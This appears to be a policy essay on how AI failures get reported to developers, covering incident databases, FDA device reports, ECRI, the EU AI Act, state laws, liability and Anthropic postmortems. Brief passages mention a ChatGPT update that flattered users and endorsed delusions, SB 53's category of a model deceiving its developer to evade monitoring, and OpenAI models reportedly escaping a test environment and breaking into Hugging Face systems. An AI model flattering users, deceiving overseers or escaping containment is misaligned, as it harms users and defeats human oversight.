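Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether to publish it. Each entry names the alleged developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, scans news headlines worldwide instead. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that such collections mostly contain events from the news, which can involve any AI system and often involve misuse. One entry described New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, but didn't identify a particular wrong result that an engineer could investigate.

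Wei and Heim (2026) add in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that these databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. A journalist is unlikely to write about a clinical note that says "chest pain" instead of "denies chest pain", so the error probably won't reach either database.

Public complaints can get an obvious fault fixed quickly. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their delusions. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think it helped that the fault affected many kinds of users and produced funny or shocking examples. An AI scribe's errors are less striking, and a doctor can't post a patient's note to complain about them.

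Courts reveal more because legal filings are usually public. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of cases in which courts dealt with invented citations and similar AI errors. It records the court, the false material, the outcome and, if known, the AI tool. Like the opinion in *United States v. Farris*, the list lacks any prompt that the lawyer didn't disclose.

These lists also depend on a judge or opponent noticing the error. An overruled case is harder to notice than an invented one because it exists, and lawyers cited overruled cases by mistake long before they had AI. Errors that a firm catches before filing never appear on the lists.

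### The FDA's device reports

The FDA has the most developed reporting system discussed here, but it covers only medical devices. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explain who must report when a device may have caused or contributed to harm.

| Who reports | What happened | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
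| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

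Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and injury reports. They may report malfunctions that harmed nobody, but they don't have to. Doctors' offices don't have to report any of these events.

Manufacturers must evaluate every complaint about a device's quality, safety or performance, even one made by phone, and decide whether to report it to the FDA. A hospital that tells the manufacturer about an error may therefore prompt a report without filing one itself.

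The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year. Before publishing them, it removes trade secrets, private medical details and the identity of the reporter and the hospital.

In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It planned to extend AEMS to devices by the end of May, replacing MAUDE. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that AEMS should make reports available sooner and easier to compare, but that it doesn't change what companies have to submit.

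#### What studies of the AI entries found

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of them, and a blood glucose monitor for 275. The paper says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its breakdown by product type implies that any four devices account for at most 82%. Even at 82%, most of the 823 devices must have had no reports.

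Many reports were also incomplete. None gave the type of place where the event happened, 32% had no event date, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43% of reports on devices in general). About 91% of the AI reports concerned malfunctions. Only two reported deaths, and neither gave any reason to think the device was involved.

Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's categories suit hardware better than AI. A model may work well overall but badly for patients with a rare disease, or get worse as a hospital's patients change. Neither problem fits easily under "malfunction". In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) applied an international coding scheme to MAUDE. They note that one of the scheme's 27 broad categories of device problem covers both ordinary software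 and AI.

One study followed 903 AI devices. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Devices with problems recorded in both MAUDE and a second monitoring tool had an estimated 2.8 times the risk of recall. The plausible range for that estimate was 0.87 to 14, so this is weak evidence that reports predict recalls.

Some gaps affect all devices. Manufacturers can sometimes combine many events in one summary report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that 57% of summary reports identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were wrongly listed as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the total.

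#### Which AI tools fall outside the system

The system doesn't cover tools used by banks and law firms because they aren't medical devices. It leaves out many hospital tools too, including most AI scribes that only draft notes. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions.

According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a tool is probably not a device under the guidance if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and explains its reasoning well enough for a clinician to judge it. A tool that interprets images or gives urgent instructions probably is a device. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots, so their vendors have to work out their position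 from more general rules.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) describes one proposal, under which model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models. This might help the FDA notice that several faulty products contain the same model, but it wouldn't send failure data back to developers.

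### The chest pain error in MAUDE

Suppose the hospital's scribe also recommends heart tests, and the FDA regulates it as a device. A doctor notices that the draft wrongly says "chest pain" and cancels an unnecessary test. Nobody is harmed, so the hospital has no duty to report, but it tells the vendor. The vendor decides that the same error could seriously injure someone and files a malfunction report. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields that the public entry could contain.

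| What the developer needs to do | What the entry would offer | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | A short description, perhaps with the sentence the scribe got wrong | Only if that sentence fails by itself |
| Locate the cause | A problem code and any explanation from the vendor | Rarely, because no field asks which language model the product uses, or which version |
| Estimate frequency | Usually one event | No, because the entry doesn't say how many notes the scribe wrote |
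| Confirm a fix | Any repair or recall the vendor reported | Only if the description includes a case the developer can rerun |

The vendor could make the entry far more useful by adding the model version and the minimal test case ("Patient denies chest pain. Reports breathlessness."). But a vendor writing for a regulator rather than for the developer's engineers has little reason to add them.

The developer would also have to find the entry. It could search by product or manufacturer, but it may not know which products contain its model, especially if vendors buy access through a cloud company. If it did find the entry, it would have to ask the vendor for more information, because the FDA removes the hospital's name.

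### Why counts of reports are not failure rates

The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate how often devices fail or to compare one device with another. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report

Suppose Scribe A writes 2 million notes and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while Scribe B writes 200,000 and gets one in 200 wrong. Scribe A makes 2,000 errors and Scribe B makes 1,000. If users report 1% of the errors, Scribe A has 20 reports and Scribe B has 10, although Scribe B fails five times as often. If a news story then prompts Scribe A's users to report 5% of errors, its number of reports rises to 100 even though the model hasn't changed.

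The TruDi Navigation System guides surgeons during sinus operations. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The device had been on sale for about three years before the change, and the later reports cover about four, so the longer period alone can't explain the increase. But nobody can tell how much the failure rate rose without knowing the number of operations. The reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that AI caused the problems.

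A manufacturer can have a high count because it is unusually diligent about reporting. Babic and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the microbe and glucose products dominate the AI reports.

Counts are more informative when they can be compared with a baseline. US health agencies watch for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports showed that the increased risk was mainly among younger men. An AI developer could supply part of a baseline, since it often knows how many requests each vendor sends, but it wouldn't know what share of the errors users reported.

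### ECRI as a trusted intermediary

A *trusted intermediary* receives confidential reports, investigates them and passes on what it learns without the confidential details. The non-profit ECRI has done this for medical devices since 1972 through its Problem Reporting Network, which is free to use. In August 2026, ECRI opened the network explicitly to AI errors. Its announcement and ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* describe what happens to a report:

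1. A clinician or hospital submits it. The hospital doesn't have to prove that AI caused the error, and it can report one that staff caught in time.
2. ECRI decides how urgent the report is, and its clinical and engineering experts investigate.
3. If they believe that a specific hazard exists, ECRI notifies the manufacturer and encourages it to correct the problem.
4. ECRI tells the person who submitted the report what it found.
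5. It adds the report to its databases. It may also publish an alert that describes the hazard and recommends what hospitals should do.

The network can accept the chest pain error even if the scribe isn't a medical device. ECRI can also ask the hospital questions, which a developer reading MAUDE can't do. The hospital would still need permission under HIPAA to include the patient's details, so an invented case would be easiest to send.

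ECRI can encourage a manufacturer to fix a fault but can't force it to. Its published description doesn't mention model developers. For a scribe, the "manufacturer" would normally be the vendor, which would have to decide whether to contact the developer. If hospitals using three different scribes all reported missing denials, ECRI would be well placed to suspect a weakness in a shared model. To confirm it, ECRI would need the vendors to reveal which models they use.

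In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the network had begun to receive AI reports. He also said the evaluation project for which ECRI is recruiting hospitals has an FDA contract and aims to measure how devices perform over time. Health Data Management reported that he didn't give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of participating hospitals. If the project succeeds, it could provide the failure rates that voluntary reports can't, though only for devices.

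#### Patient safety organisations

ECRI and its subsidiary, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, also run a patient safety organisation, which has collected more than 8 million reports of safety events. Because the reports come from many hospitals, the organisation can look for the same error in more than one place.

The organisation could announce that scribes at several hospitals are reversing patients' denials, but it generally couldn't forward one hospital's analysis to the developer, because patient safety work product is confidential. Engineers would learn from the announcement what to test for, much as they would from an Anthropic Insights summary. ECRI considers its problem network and patient safety organisations complementary and encourages hospitals to use both.

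### The aviation model

People who propose confidential reporting for AI often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used it since 1976 to report hazards and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates them, but NASA runs the system. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. People are more willing to trust NASA because it can't punish an airline and it keeps reporters anonymous.

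NASA's analysts read each report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove details that identify the reporter and add the report to a public database. If they see a hazard, they alert whoever can correct it, such as the FAA or an aircraft manufacturer. A similar system for AI could alert the model's developer.

The comparison with aviation works best for the hospital. A pilot who misread an instrument can usually describe the error without revealing confidential information about others, and a doctor can do nearly the same when reporting an erroneous "denies chest pain". But a transfer missing from a bank's suspicious activity report wouldn't be safe to describe even with the bank's name removed. An AI reporting system would therefore need staff who can remove names and staff who can turn confidential cases into safe test cases.

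Aviation also has an independent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It lets outside experts and companies take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim note that companies join partly to get access to the information. A similar body for AI could bring the deployer, vendor and developer together to examine one serious failure, but investigating every faulty note this way would be far too expensive.

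### Finance and law

Banks already share some confidential information through FS-ISAC, a member-owned organisation that circulates warnings about cyber threats and lets members contribute anonymously. An attack that tricks a bank's AI assistant into revealing account data would fit its purpose, but an AI-written draft that leaves out a transfer would not, because the omission is not a cyber threat. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a similar centre for AI, which would also share information about security threats.

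ORX, an association of financial firms, pools its members' records of operational losses without revealing which firm suffered each one. This pool is a better model for reporting AI failures than a database of attacks alone, because it also covers mistakes. But a faulty AI draft that an analyst corrected in time wouldn't appear there, because it caused no loss.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards customers' complaints to their bank, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found worrying trends in the complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in it. They think the bureau focuses too much on settling individual complaints. Customers also can't complain about errors they never see, such as those in a suspicious activity report.

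Law firms appear to have no confidential system for reporting AI errors to one another or to developers. Their malpractice insurers may learn of an error that could lead to a claim, and bar authorities may learn of misconduct, but neither has much reason to investigate a research tool that cited an overruled case if the lawyer caught the error in time.

### Proposed reporting systems

Gailmard and colleagues propose an adverse event reporting system for AI that a government would run or help run. Companies would have to report a few clearly defined, severe events, and anyone could report less serious ones voluntarily. Requiring companies to report more might produce a flood of poor reports. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government could start small and expand the system without creating a new agency. Most errors that a doctor or bank analyst catches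 in time would fall under voluntary reporting, so the system would miss them unless staff chose to report them.

Longpre and colleagues' proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), is more useful for engineers because its standard form is designed to help developers reproduce faults and decide which to fix first. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would publish known flaws and track developers' responses. It could also warn several developers at once, since models with similar training data or designs often share flaws. The researchers also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith. They designed the system mainly for outside testers, but a hospital with a minimal test case could use the same form.

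Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, which means collecting many reports about one AI system and looking for patterns in them. In their example, a hospital system collects clinicians' comments about an AI scribe, along with the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. If the hospital system discovered that the scribe tends to make mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule, it could warn its clinicians and tell the vendor.

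Who runs a reporting system affects what it can achieve. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix problems, but may ignore inconvenient reports. A hospital has the original notes but sees only its own failures. An outside body can compare hospitals and put pressure on the developer, but may know little beyond the reports. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

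Wei and Heim describe a network in which farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and government agencies share information about pesticide poisonings. Organisations could share what they know about AI failures in a similar way. For the chest pain error, the hospital could report the sentence the scribe got wrong, the vendor could add its instructions and the model version, and the developer could record whether it reproduced the failure. Someone would have to link the three reports, and the vendor would have to agree to say whose model it uses.

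## What makes deployers report or stay silent?

Deployers mostly decide for themselves whether to report an AI failure. Recent AI laws require reports only of severe events, so they probably don't cover an AI scribe that leaves the word "denies" out of a patient's note, an AI-written draft at a bank that omits a transfer, or a legal research tool that cites an overruled case. A deployer that reports such an error uses staff time and creates a document that a court could later demand, while the developer's other customers get most of the benefit.

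### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include consumer credit-scoring tools and many AI medical devices. The Act calls the company that sells such a system under its own name the *provider*. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool built on a language model, the provider is normally the application vendor, not the model's developer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe, inform the provider "where relevant", and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system.

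The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Neither article specifies which data a deployer has to send, so a hospital could probably satisfy both without giving the vendor an error count. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. The monitoring duty would become much more useful if the template included error counts by model version.

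The firmest deadlines apply to a *serious incident*, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The table combines Article 26 with the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
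|---|---|---|
| Any serious incident | Deployer to provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |
| Most serious incidents | Provider to the authorities | 15 days |
| A death | Provider to the authorities | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or unlawful harm across several EU countries | Provider to the authorities | 2 days |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's reporting duties. The draft's examples include a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a harmful misdiagnosis, and a credit tool that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, so a bank refuses them a loan.

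Other parts of the draft narrow the duty to report. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a vendor could argue that a doctor made such an error by signing a note without reading it. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, so a single wrongly refused loan may not be reportable.

Banks and medical device makers get special treatment because other laws already regulate them:

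- A bank meets the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules in financial services law.
- Providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. In the draft's example, a lending model uses postcodes and systematically rejects people from minority neighbourhoods. Major technical failures go to financial regulators instead.
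- Providers of AI medical devices also report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. Injuries and deaths fall under the EU's device laws.

A provider must also investigate each serious incident, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A vendor that uses a hosted model may find this hard, because the developer can update the model in the meantime.

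Deployers don't have these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The provider's duty to report starts on 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Article 73*, but it probably has little practical effect until the other high-risk rules apply.

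Even then, the three invented errors would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. A scribe that only drafts notes is often not a medical device. The list of high-risk uses excludes tools that detect financial fraud, and it covers tools that help judges but not law firms.

#### A channel to the model's developer

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that developers who sign the code must give application vendors, users and others a clear channel for reporting incidents. These developers must also notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60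 days of resolving the incident.

A hospital could use this channel to reach the developer without going through the vendor. But nobody has to use it, and the code doesn't require the developer to investigate errors that fall short of a serious incident.

### California, New York and the gaps GovAI found

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports from developers of the most powerful models, not from deployers. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

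SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose in a clinical note could kill a patient without meeting either threshold.

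These laws can also miss dramatic events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) reports that California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

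GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, and regulators would check that developers carried out these plans and that the lessons reached the rest of the industry.

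These proposals concern frontier developers and severe events, so they wouldn't require a hospital to report a faulty note. The requirement to share lessons would still be useful for ordinary errors. A rule on preserving data would have to account for zero data retention (ZDR).

*Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override both states' incident-reporting laws but leave room for state laws on deployers.

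### A report can become evidence

Suppose a hospital tells its vendor in March that the scribe reversed denials in 14 of 2,000 notes. In June, the same error leads to a needless procedure that injures a patient. The patient's lawyer could use the March report to show that the hospital knew about the fault and kept using the scribe. Privilege or patient safety rules may protect the hospital's internal analysis, but they are unlikely to protect its report to the vendor.

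Staying silent has legal risks too. Doctors who noticed the errors can testify, and their corrections may survive in the software's logs. US federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, though many will admit the report that led to it. The most damaging document for a hospital is probably a report that nobody acted on. A hospital that reported the fault, warned its doctors and pressed the vendor for a fix has a better defence than one that did nothing.

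#### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Courts can also demand the logs that developers keep. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the order disregarded users' privacy, according to *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025).

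OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order also covered business customers using the API without ZDR, but not API customers with ZDR or ChatGPT Enterprise customers. For more than four months, until OpenAI's obligation ended on 26 September 2025, a scribe vendor on the default terms couldn't rely on OpenAI to delete its customers' text after 30 days. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately, and only a small legal and security team could open it.

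In November, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to give the publishers in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. OpenAI had offered to search them itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang cited a California case in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records.

District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he found the reduced sample, the de-identification and a protective order to be sufficient safeguards. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

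The 20 million conversations came from consumers, so the ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat a hospital's patient notes. But a developer can't hand over text it doesn't have, so a hospital's lawyers could reasonably choose zero data retention (ZDR), even though it makes failures harder to investigate.

### Blame, time and who benefits

Hospitals miss much of the harm that happens inside them, even without AI. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff hadn't recognised 62% of the harmful events as reportable, and they hadn't reported another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. A 2025 follow-up found that hospitals had still failed to capture about half of such harm.

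Fear of blame plausibly explains some of the silence, especially when a doctor has signed a wrong note. But the 2012 figures suggest that many staff stay silent because they don't think an event is reportable. Doctors may be even less likely to report an AI error that they corrected in ten seconds, because they see the correction as ordinary editing. A button that saves the correction would probably help more than a reminder about the duty to report.

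Someone then has to turn the correction into a report. Suppose forty hospitals use the same AI scribe, and fixing a fault would save each of them $100 a year in corrections. Preparing a test case and getting legal approval for it costs $600. The fix would save the forty hospitals $4,000 a year in total, but the one that reports the fault would spend $600 to save $100 a year, so each has a reason to wait for another to report it.

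Legal risk can nearly double the cost of reporting. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of adding $500,000 to a settlement, the hospital's expected cost rises by $500, from $600 to $1,100. The report would still save it only $100.

#### Who pays when a patient is harmed

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published an issue brief on liability that gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the technology is outside their control.

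*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a hospital or doctor pay for losses that the vendor's product caused. The clauses give vendors less reason to look for faults. In an Alabama case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

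In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Hospitals and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

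This protection could make doctors more willing to report errors they had no way of noticing. It would do less for a doctor who signed a faulty note without reading it, since the report might show that the doctor hadn't used the scribe as intended. If vendors became liable instead, they would have more reason to fix faults, but also more reason to deny that a fault caused an injury.

### Why a developer may not want the report

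If a developer receives 1,000 reports in a week and each takes 20 minutes to sort, sorting alone takes about 333 hours, a week's work for more than eight full-time staff. Many reports will describe problems the developer can't fix, such as a hospital's confusing template or a fault in the vendor's software.

A developer that has received 200 reports of reversed denials also can't easily claim it didn't know. Reporting laws can further discourage developers from collecting reports, because legal deadlines often start when a company learns of an incident. A developer could reduce the risk by fixing serious faults promptly, but it can't fix every weakness in a language model, and some reports will remain unresolved for years.

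Developers also have their own reasons to prefer invented test cases to confidential transcripts, which are burdensome to hold. Wang noted that OpenAI had spent two and a half months de-identifying the 20 million conversations. The publishers later alleged in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had removed so much that the sample was "unusable". OpenAI also promises ZDR customers that its staff can't review their content, so asking for failed transcripts could alarm customers who chose the service for that promise.

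### Contract clauses

A hospital can require its vendor to respond to reports. A useful clause would commit the vendor to:

- say within ten working days whether it reproduced the failure
- forward suspected model faults to the developer, without the hospital's name
- tell all its customers about a confirmed fault
- report the result when the developer replies

In return, the hospital could agree to send a monthly error count and any test cases it has made. Data Privacy + Security Insider also advises customers to specify in the contract what data the vendor keeps, for how long, and how it would de-identify that data if a court demanded it.

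Clauses like these need no new law, but a small clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may also oppose broad indemnities against losses, especially if they use the data to improve models for other clients. The developer is bound only if its contract with the vendor contains a matching promise. A hospital that promises to report every error breaches the contract whenever a doctor overlooks one, so the clause should cover only errors that staff have confirmed.

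### Legal protection for reporters

Governments could limit how others use a report. The California Legislature exempted SB 53 incident reports from public records requests. The Commission's template for general-purpose models makes clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Individual employees also need protection, and CSIS points out that the RAISE Act doesn't provide it.

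Broad protection could leave injured patients without the evidence they need. If the March report were secret, the patient injured in June might never learn that the hospital had known about the fault. A narrower law could keep the report itself out of court while leaving the notes, logs and witnesses available, much as the rules on patient safety work product do. It could also limit protection to reports that deployers send promptly. A hospital's lawyers might still worry until courts had applied the law a few times.

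### Payment and discounts

In the forty-hospital example, a $600 credit from the vendor would make reporting worthwhile for a hospital with little legal risk. The vendor would also gain if fixing the fault were worth more than $600 to it.

Payment could attract trivial or duplicate reports, so the vendor should pay only for new failures that it can reproduce. Deployers might also hold back a fault to negotiate a better price. Under HIPAA, a hospital generally can't accept payment for protected health information without the patient's authorisation, and a discount can count as payment. Any credit to a hospital should therefore be for an invented or properly de-identified case. A law firm would have to avoid any arrangement that rewarded it for disclosing a client's information.

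### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report would reduce the advantage of waiting for others to do so. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but leave the reporting of near misses and operational failures voluntary. This resembles the system that Gailmard and colleagues favour.

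If near misses also had to be reported, staff would need a definition they could apply. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their own definition includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, so it could cover thousands of corrected notes. Cybersecurity also lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

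A duty to report can also discourage deployers from looking for errors. If a hospital must report every error it knows about, the simplest way to comply is to stop checking. Regulators could require checks of a random sample of clinical notes, but that would be expensive for small clinics, and the results would go to an agency rather than to the model developer's engineers.

For ordinary errors, the duty would be better placed on vendors and developers. They could be required to offer a reporting channel, answer within a fixed time and warn other customers about confirmed faults. The EU's code of practice already requires the channel, but only for serious incidents. If it covered smaller errors too, nobody would have to decide whether a missing "denies" counts as an incident, and a hospital that reported one would at least get an answer.

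## Do developers get enough information to fix systemic weaknesses?

Developers probably get enough information to fix faults that are common or easy to reproduce with invented text, but probably not enough to find failures that are rare or appear only in long, confidential records. Developers have taken weeks to trace a fault even in chatbots and coding tools, whose users can complain freely.

### Two investigations at Anthropic

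Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three faults in the systems that ran its models. The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The other two faults began in late August, and one occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

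Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. Privacy controls slowed the engineers, and the company's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

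A hospital would have had little chance of spotting this fault in the early weeks. If it wrote 5,000 notes a month with one request each, about 40 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and many of the resulting notes may have looked normal.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar delay in spring 2026. Users said that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced this to three changes in the product:

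- On 4 March, it reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it tried to save money for users by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when they returned to a session after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
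- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced these problems at first. Two unrelated changes hid the second fault, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. A broader set of evaluations later detected a 3% drop caused by the instruction to be brief. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online.

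None of these six faults was in a model itself, so they are only indirect evidence about systemic weaknesses. But Anthropic had engineers using Claude Code every day and many users who could publicly post examples of failures. The developer of a model inside a hospital's AI scribe usually has neither.

### What practitioners say is missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about monitoring from across the industry. The team, who work at or recently left the US standards agency NIST, reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One gap it identifies is an "immature information sharing ecosystem", in which developers may not know how customers use their models and workshop participants didn't know where to report a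 model's bad behaviour.

Participants also complained that nobody has much incentive to report incidents, and that people monitoring a model lack reliable correct answers to check its output against. Asking users for feedback doesn't solve this. One participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

The NIST work records what practitioners find difficult, so it can't show how many weaknesses go unfixed as a result. It does suggest that the difficulty extends beyond hospitals and beyond any one developer. Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, similarly found that developers may lack data on how their models perform in use, while the companies that build applications have the data but may be unable to share it because of privacy rules and competition. A scribe vendor, for example,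 may not want its supplier to know how often its product fails, especially if the supplier might launch a rival scribe.

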